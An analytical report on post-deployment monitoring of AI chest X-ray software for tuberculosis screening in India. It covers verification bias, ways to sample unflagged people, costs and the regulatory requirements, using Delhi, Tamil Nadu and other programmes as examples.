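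A trial under way in three urban areas of Telangana should provide firmer evidence about screening methods. The Union and its partners plan to cover 250,000 people in three yearly rounds, comparing handheld X-rays with CAD software against cheap tests that staff can run near the patient. Because the trial is randomised, differences between neighbourhoods should affect the results much less than they did in Tamil Nadu. Recruitment should finish in mid-2028.

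That comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of the X-ray. To do so, a state could randomly assign camp days to have X-rays read by software or by a remote radiologist, with the same machines and sputum transport for both. It would then count the confirmed cases, the tests and the people who left before giving a sample in each group. Delhi held about 400 camps a month, so it could run such a trial without adding any.

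## Post-deployment monitoring: what is measured once the software is in use

The Delhi programme's published figures cover only the people its software flagged. Post-deployment monitoring is needed to find out how many of the other 150,191 people had tuberculosis and whether the software worked as well in March 2026 as in July 2025, because the published figures cannot show either.

Programmes often have something that looks like monitoring but can miss faults in the software. Dashboards, like the one Saha and colleagues describe for qXR, count activity such as X-rays taken and cases found. Those counts can all rise while the software misses a larger share of cases. Complaint reporting depends on somebody noticing a fault, but a person whose case is missed looks like anyone else who is sent home. A repeat validation study tests the software on a chosen set of X-rays, so it can confirm that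 a version still works but miss a wrong threshold on one district's laptops.

Monitoring means repeating the same measurements on ordinary patients every month. It also requires deciding in advance which results will prompt action.

### What to record

| Record | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Software version and installation date | Results that changed after an update |
| Threshold | A laptop with the wrong setting |
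| X-ray machine | Poor images from one unit |
| Image failures | People who never got a score |
| Share of people flagged | A shift in scores |
| Share of tested people confirmed | Too many false flags, or a laboratory problem |
| Results by sex, age and past tuberculosis | A group whose cases the software often misses |
| Outcomes of people not flagged | Missed cases |

A laptop could log the first five measures automatically. The share of people flagged, or flag rate, is the quickest to use because it needs no laboratory results. Delhi's 21 machines averaged about 890 X-rays each per month, and the software flagged 10.9% of people. With that many X-rays, chance alone would usually move one machine's monthly rate by no more than two percentage points either way, so a machine that flagged 15% would be worth a visit.

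The share of people flagged can vary for reasons other than the software. Every district in Tamil Nadu used the same version of Genki and the same threshold, but the accuracy figures from Frederick and colleagues imply that it flagged about 10% of people in Pudukkottai and 22% in Tirunelveli. A fixed version should give the same image file the same score every time, so any gradual drift in performance comes from changes in the patients, the machines or the way the images are processed.

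Having people read the same X-rays helps separate these causes. *Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis* describes district clinics in Vietnam where physicians read every X-ray alongside the software for nine months of 2022. The software flagged 12.9% of X-rays in the first three months and 16.3% in the last three. The physicians also flagged more, rising from 8.2% to 11.1%, and the number of clinics grew from five to eight, so much of the increase probably came from a change in who was being X-rayed.

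The flag rate is almost useless for detecting missed cases. If 974 of the 168,568 people X-rayed in Delhi had tuberculosis and the software flagged 877 of them, its sensitivity would be 90%. If its sensitivity then fell to 70%, it would flag 195 fewer people, and the flag rate would fall only from 10.9% to 10.8%. The share of molecular tests that were positive would fall more, from 5.2% to about 4.1%, but it would also fall if tuberculosis became rarer or the laboratory's tests got worse.

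The confirmed share also depends on what counts as confirmation. *Evaluating the Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence-based Chest X-Ray Screening* reports that 87% of flagged patients at one health centre in Chhattisgarh were diagnosed with tuberculosis, compared with 22% at another. Across all three sites the figure was 45%, but about half of the diagnosed patients had only a doctor's diagnosis, and 23% of the people tested had a positive laboratory result. A doctor who has seen the software's flag may be readier to diagnose tuberculosis, so a programme should count the two kinds of diagnosis separately.

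### Why testing only flagged people hides the misses

Calculating sensitivity requires a count of all tuberculosis cases, but Delhi's published counts, as The Pioneer reported them, include only the cases the software flagged. Everyone with a confirmatory test result had been flagged, whether or not they had tuberculosis. An analyst who used only these people would calculate a sensitivity of 100%, because all 877 known cases were flagged, and a specificity of 0%. Both figures are meaningless because of verification bias, which arises when the screening result influences who gets the confirmatory test.

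Testing a few unflagged people does not remove the bias if staff choose them for their symptoms. In Tamil Nadu, Genki's reported sensitivity was 100% in Tiruchirappalli and 85% in Vellore. The analysis counted untested people as healthy, so a district that tested fewer unflagged people would find fewer missed cases and report higher sensitivity. The published margin of error for Tiruchirappalli, 100% to 100%, is an artefact of the method. The analysts repeatedly resampled the same patients, and no sample could include a missed case because the original data contained none.

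Frederick and colleagues also report that 99.9% of the people the software did not flag were free of tuberculosis, and conclude that a negative result is highly reliable. Staff found the disease in only about 0.5% of the people they X-rayed, so software that never flagged anyone would have scored about 99.5% on this measure.

A large project in the Philippines had a similar problem. Raising qXR's threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 appeared to increase the share of missed cases from 4.4% to 10.0%, according to *Beyond overall accuracy*. Staff had not tested most of the unflagged people, so the true shares could be much higher.

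A programme can avoid the bias by choosing unflagged people at random and scaling up what it finds:

estimated missed cases = cases found in the sample / share of unflagged people tested

If Delhi had tested one in 30 unflagged people, about 5,000 in all, and found three cases, the estimate would be 90 missed cases and a sensitivity of 91%. Adding the three cases to the 877 without scaling them up would give 99.7%. Where staff already test everyone with symptoms, analysts should count those people separately and not multiply their cases by 30, because the whole group was tested.

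### How many tests Delhi would need

The number of tests depends on how rare missed cases are. If the software's sensitivity in Delhi was 90%, the calculation is:

- all cases among the people X-rayed: 877 / 0.90 = 974
- missed cases: 974 − 877 = 97
- rate among unflagged people: 97 / 150,191 = 0.065%, or about one in 1,540
- tests needed to find ten of them: 10 / 0.00065 = about 15,400

That is nearly as many tests as the programme ran on flagged people in nine months. At INR 960 each, they would cost about INR 14.8 million. If they found ten cases, the true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 83% to 95%.

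The calculation treats the molecular test as perfect. If one healthy person in 1,000 falsely tested positive, 15,400 tests would produce about 15 false positives, more than the ten real cases. The programme would have to check every positive result with another sample.

The sputum test also misses people who are ill. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* reports on 483 people in South Africa who lived with patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis. Testing a single routine sputum sample detected only 7 of the 23 who had the disease at the start. Of the people whose X-rays scored above the software's recommended thresholds but whose routine test was negative, over 30% were found to have tuberculosis on more intensive testing or during follow-up. These contacts were at unusually high risk, but the finding means the Delhi calculation covers only disease that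 one sputum test can detect.

The calculation makes two smaller simplifications about missing samples. It ignores that some of the 15,400 people would be unable to cough up sputum. In Uganda, about 10% of those asked could not, although everyone asked there had a score of at least 0.1. It also ignores the 1,511 people in Delhi whom the software flagged but who never completed a test. If about 79 of them had tuberculosis, the software flagged 956 cases, and a sensitivity of 90% would mean it missed 106 cases instead of 97.

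A smaller sample can still reveal a serious failure. With 5,000 tests, Delhi would expect to find about three cases if the software's sensitivity was 90%, and about 12 or 13 if it was 70%. The programme could decide beforehand to investigate if it found eight or more. That rule would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time and would miss a sensitivity of 70% about 7% of the time. The smaller sample would cost INR 4.8 million, a third as much as the larger one, because it only has to separate acceptable software from bad software.

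### Testing just below the threshold

Programmes have cheaper ways to look for missed cases, but each has its own bias. One is to test everybody who scores just below the threshold for being flagged. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, staff would also collect sputum from people who score between 0.4 and 0.5.

This finds cases efficiently. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* reports that 11 of 498 people tested in that band in Uganda had a positive result (one in 45). The team started with a threshold of 0.5 and lowered it to 0.2 and then 0.1 over five months, partly to use spare laboratory capacity for research. A programme can do the same when its laboratory has spare capacity.

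Results from people who score just below the threshold are good evidence on whether to lower it slightly, but they cannot give the overall sensitivity, because most people score far below the threshold. In Uganda, if 0.1% of the untested people who scored under 0.1 had tuberculosis, that group would account for about half of all the cases missed at a threshold of 0.5. If 0.3% did, it would account for about three quarters.

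A programme can fix this by also testing a small random fraction of the people with the lowest scores. It would then estimate the total cases in each score group by dividing the cases found by the share of that group tested. Covering the low scorers would take thousands of tests, but the programme would find more cases with the same number of tests than if it sampled all unflagged people at the same rate.

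### Having a radiologist check a random sample

A radiologist can do much of the sorting that a laboratory would otherwise do. The programme sends a radiologist a random sample of the X-rays that the software did not flag, without the software's scores. Staff then trace the people whose X-rays look suspicious and ask them for sputum. One radiologist reading 200 X-rays a day would need 77 working days to read 15,400. If 3% looked suspicious, the programme would need 462 sputum tests.

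The estimate would be too favourable to the software, because some tuberculosis does not show on an X-ray. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* reports that X-rays were abnormal in an average of 83% of confirmed cases across 17 surveys. In rural South Africa, a radiologist read the X-rays of 19 of 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis as normal, according to *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*.

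The radiologist would probably do worse than that on X-rays the software had already cleared, because few of the cases left would be easy to spot. If the sample contained ten cases and the radiologist spotted four, the programme would estimate 39 missed cases and a sensitivity of 96%, when the true sensitivity was 90%. Some of the people called back would also not come.

Radiologist review is still a good way to catch obvious errors. A low score on an X-ray that shows a clear cavity, or on one that cuts off the top of a lung, suggests a fault that staff can fix. Reviewing a few hundred X-rays a month from each state would be enough to look for common problems.

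### Linking low scores to later diagnoses

If Ni-kshay, the national patient database, also holds the scores of people screened at camps, an analyst could search for those who scored below the threshold but were diagnosed within the next few months. This would need no new tests, and someone could recheck the original X-rays to see what the software had missed.

This method has been used before. *Accuracy of an automated system for tuberculosis detection on chest radiographs* (Melendez, Hogeweg and colleagues, 2018) compared software scores for 38,961 X-rays from a mobile screening programme with notified cases of tuberculosis. Only 87 of the people had a diagnosis, so such a study needs many records.

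Record linkage undercounts missed cases because some patients recover, move away or die without a diagnosis. Others may appear in the database under a different spelling of their name or a new identity number. A low score might also delay a diagnosis by reassuring the patient or the doctor.

It also counts people who were healthy when screened and fell ill later. At the national rate of 187 new cases per 100,000 people, about 280 of Delhi's 150,191 unflagged people would develop tuberculosis within a year, even if the software had missed nobody. That is nearly three times the 97 missed cases in the calculation above. A three-month window would reduce the number of new cases counted to about 70, but leave less time for missed cases to be diagnosed.

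The total from linkage is therefore a poor estimate of sensitivity, but comparisons are more reliable. If two versions of the software screened similar people in the same districts, and later diagnoses among unflagged people were twice as common with one version, the programme would have a strong reason to investigate.

### Re-running a fixed set of X-rays

Software updates are the easiest change to check. Before any camp installs a new version, the state runs the old and new versions on a stored set of X-rays with laboratory results. Staff compare how many cases each version finds and how many people it flags at the current threshold. They then adjust the threshold, reject the update or approve it.

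*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* used a set of 2,708 X-rays, 280 of them from people with a positive molecular test. At the old threshold of 0.217, the new version found 6.7% more cases but required 36.4% more tests. A programme with a similar set could measure such changes before the extra samples reached its laboratory.

The set has verification bias. It came from a programme that X-rayed 30,135 people and tested only 3,231 of them, mostly those in whom a radiologist had found signs of tuberculosis. Normal X-rays are therefore scarce in it, and according to the study it should not be used to choose a threshold for a programme. A state could add several thousand ordinary camp X-rays without laboratory results, which would help it predict the new flag rate but not measure sensitivity.

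A fixed set of test X-rays can't reveal a worn-out X-ray machine or a change in the people who come to screening camps, because the images in it never change. The state must also keep the images away from companies, which could train their software on them. BODH, the government's benchmarking platform, could hold the set.

### Correcting the figures with a model

Statistical models can extract more information from the tests a programme has already run. *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* applied a latent class model to Kenya's 2016 prevalence survey, in which 8,966 of 63,050 participants (14.2%) had a sputum test. The model treats each person's true disease status as unknown and estimates it from the software's score, a clinical officer's reading of the X-ray, symptoms, age, sex, past tuberculosis and any sputum results. With sensitivity set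 at 95%, the model estimated the specificity of CAD4TB version 6 at 83.3%.

*Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* applied a similar model to a South African screening study to correct for both untested people and imperfect sputum tests.

The model has to assume how the scores, symptoms and test results relate in people nobody tested. *Beyond overall accuracy* cites a survey in Lesotho where changing how untested people were handled raised the estimated prevalence of tuberculosis from 0.83% to 2.72%. An Indian programme could use a model to get more information from a random sample, but without such a sample, the model's estimates would depend largely on assumptions.

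### What India requires and what it has published

On paper, India expects companies that hold device licences to monitor for bias and drift. CDSCO also expects them to assess performance periodically on real-world data, but only "where feasible". Its list of surveillance activities covers AI "hallucinations", false or invented output that a model produces with high confidence. These are a bigger concern for software that writes reports than for software that gives a score.

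Companies must report incidents to the licensing authority and "may" also report adverse events to the Materiovigilance Programme of India, a national scheme that collects reports of harm from medical devices. Neither channel is well suited to capturing missed tuberculosis, so an absence of reported incidents would be weak evidence that CAD software was finding cases. WHO's draft prequalification specification, *Screening and Triage of TB Using Computer Aided Detection Software* (2024), asks companies for incident and recall rates as well as the reports themselves. Rates are more useful than counts because they account for the number of installations.

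The tuberculosis programme's 2023 guide to handheld X-ray machines does not assign anyone to check the software's threshold. International advice has also been limited. The monitoring and evaluation section of the Stop TB Partnership's 115-page guide is about a page long.

Ni-kshay is the obvious place to keep monitoring data because camp staff already enter people there every day. Each record would need the software's score, the product and version, the threshold, the X-ray machine and a note of any failed image. The public campaign totals do not include a count of X-rays scored by software, but the database may still contain these fields. The programme could show whether it does by publishing its data-entry form.

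Published results from Indian programmes come mainly from one-off evaluations. The Delhi counts cover only flagged people, as does the Chhattisgarh study, which analysed people who scored 0.65 or more. During the study's eight months, its three facilities notified 173 tuberculosis patients, 11 more than the study confirmed among flagged people. Those 11 could include cases the software missed, patients excluded from the analysis or people who never had an X-ray. Linking the records could show which. The Tamil Nadu study comes closest to an audit because staff also tested some unflagged people, though they did not select these people at random.

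None of these three evaluations measures whether accuracy changed over time.

Some monitoring may well be unpublished. Companies may track drift internally, the regulator may hold surveillance reports, and some district officers may check the flag rate weekly. This work could prevent harm, but unless the results are published, officers in other states cannot use them to choose a product or a threshold, and researchers cannot check whether the monitoring would have detected a problem.

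### Would the tests be better spent on finding patients?

A programme manager could reasonably object to testing thousands of people the software did not flag just to improve a statistic. In Delhi, 15,400 tests would find about 800 patients among flagged people, but only ten among unflagged people.

A district that cannot test everyone its software flags should clear that backlog before it runs an audit. In Delhi, 1,511 flagged people had no test result. Testing them would probably have found about 79 tuberculosis patients, or one for every 19 tests, and no audit could find patients at that rate.

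The argument is weaker once flagged people are getting their tests. To find 800 more patients, Delhi would then have to X-ray another 141,000 people to flag enough of them for testing, and those camps would cost far more than the tests.

Audits could be done for each product rather than in every district. The national campaign ran more than 30 million molecular tests in 23 months. Testing 15,400 unflagged people at camps for each of three products, such as qXR, Genki and DeepCXR, would take about 46,000 tests, or 0.15% of that total. The results would inform the screening of millions of people. The programme's published figures would be the same whether sensitivity in Delhi was 90%, with about 97 patients missed in nine months, or 70%, with about 376 missed.

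An audit is worth its cost only if somebody can act on it. A state whose laboratories cannot handle the extra tests from a lower threshold, and whose contract ties it to one product, could do little if an audit showed it was missing patients. Such a state should start with a version log and a monthly check of flag rates, which cost almost nothing. *Beyond overall accuracy* includes both in a minimum package for programmes with few resources, along with periodic random testing of unflagged people and agreed triggers for action. Before ordering the random tests, a programme should name the official who will decide what to do if they find too many cases.
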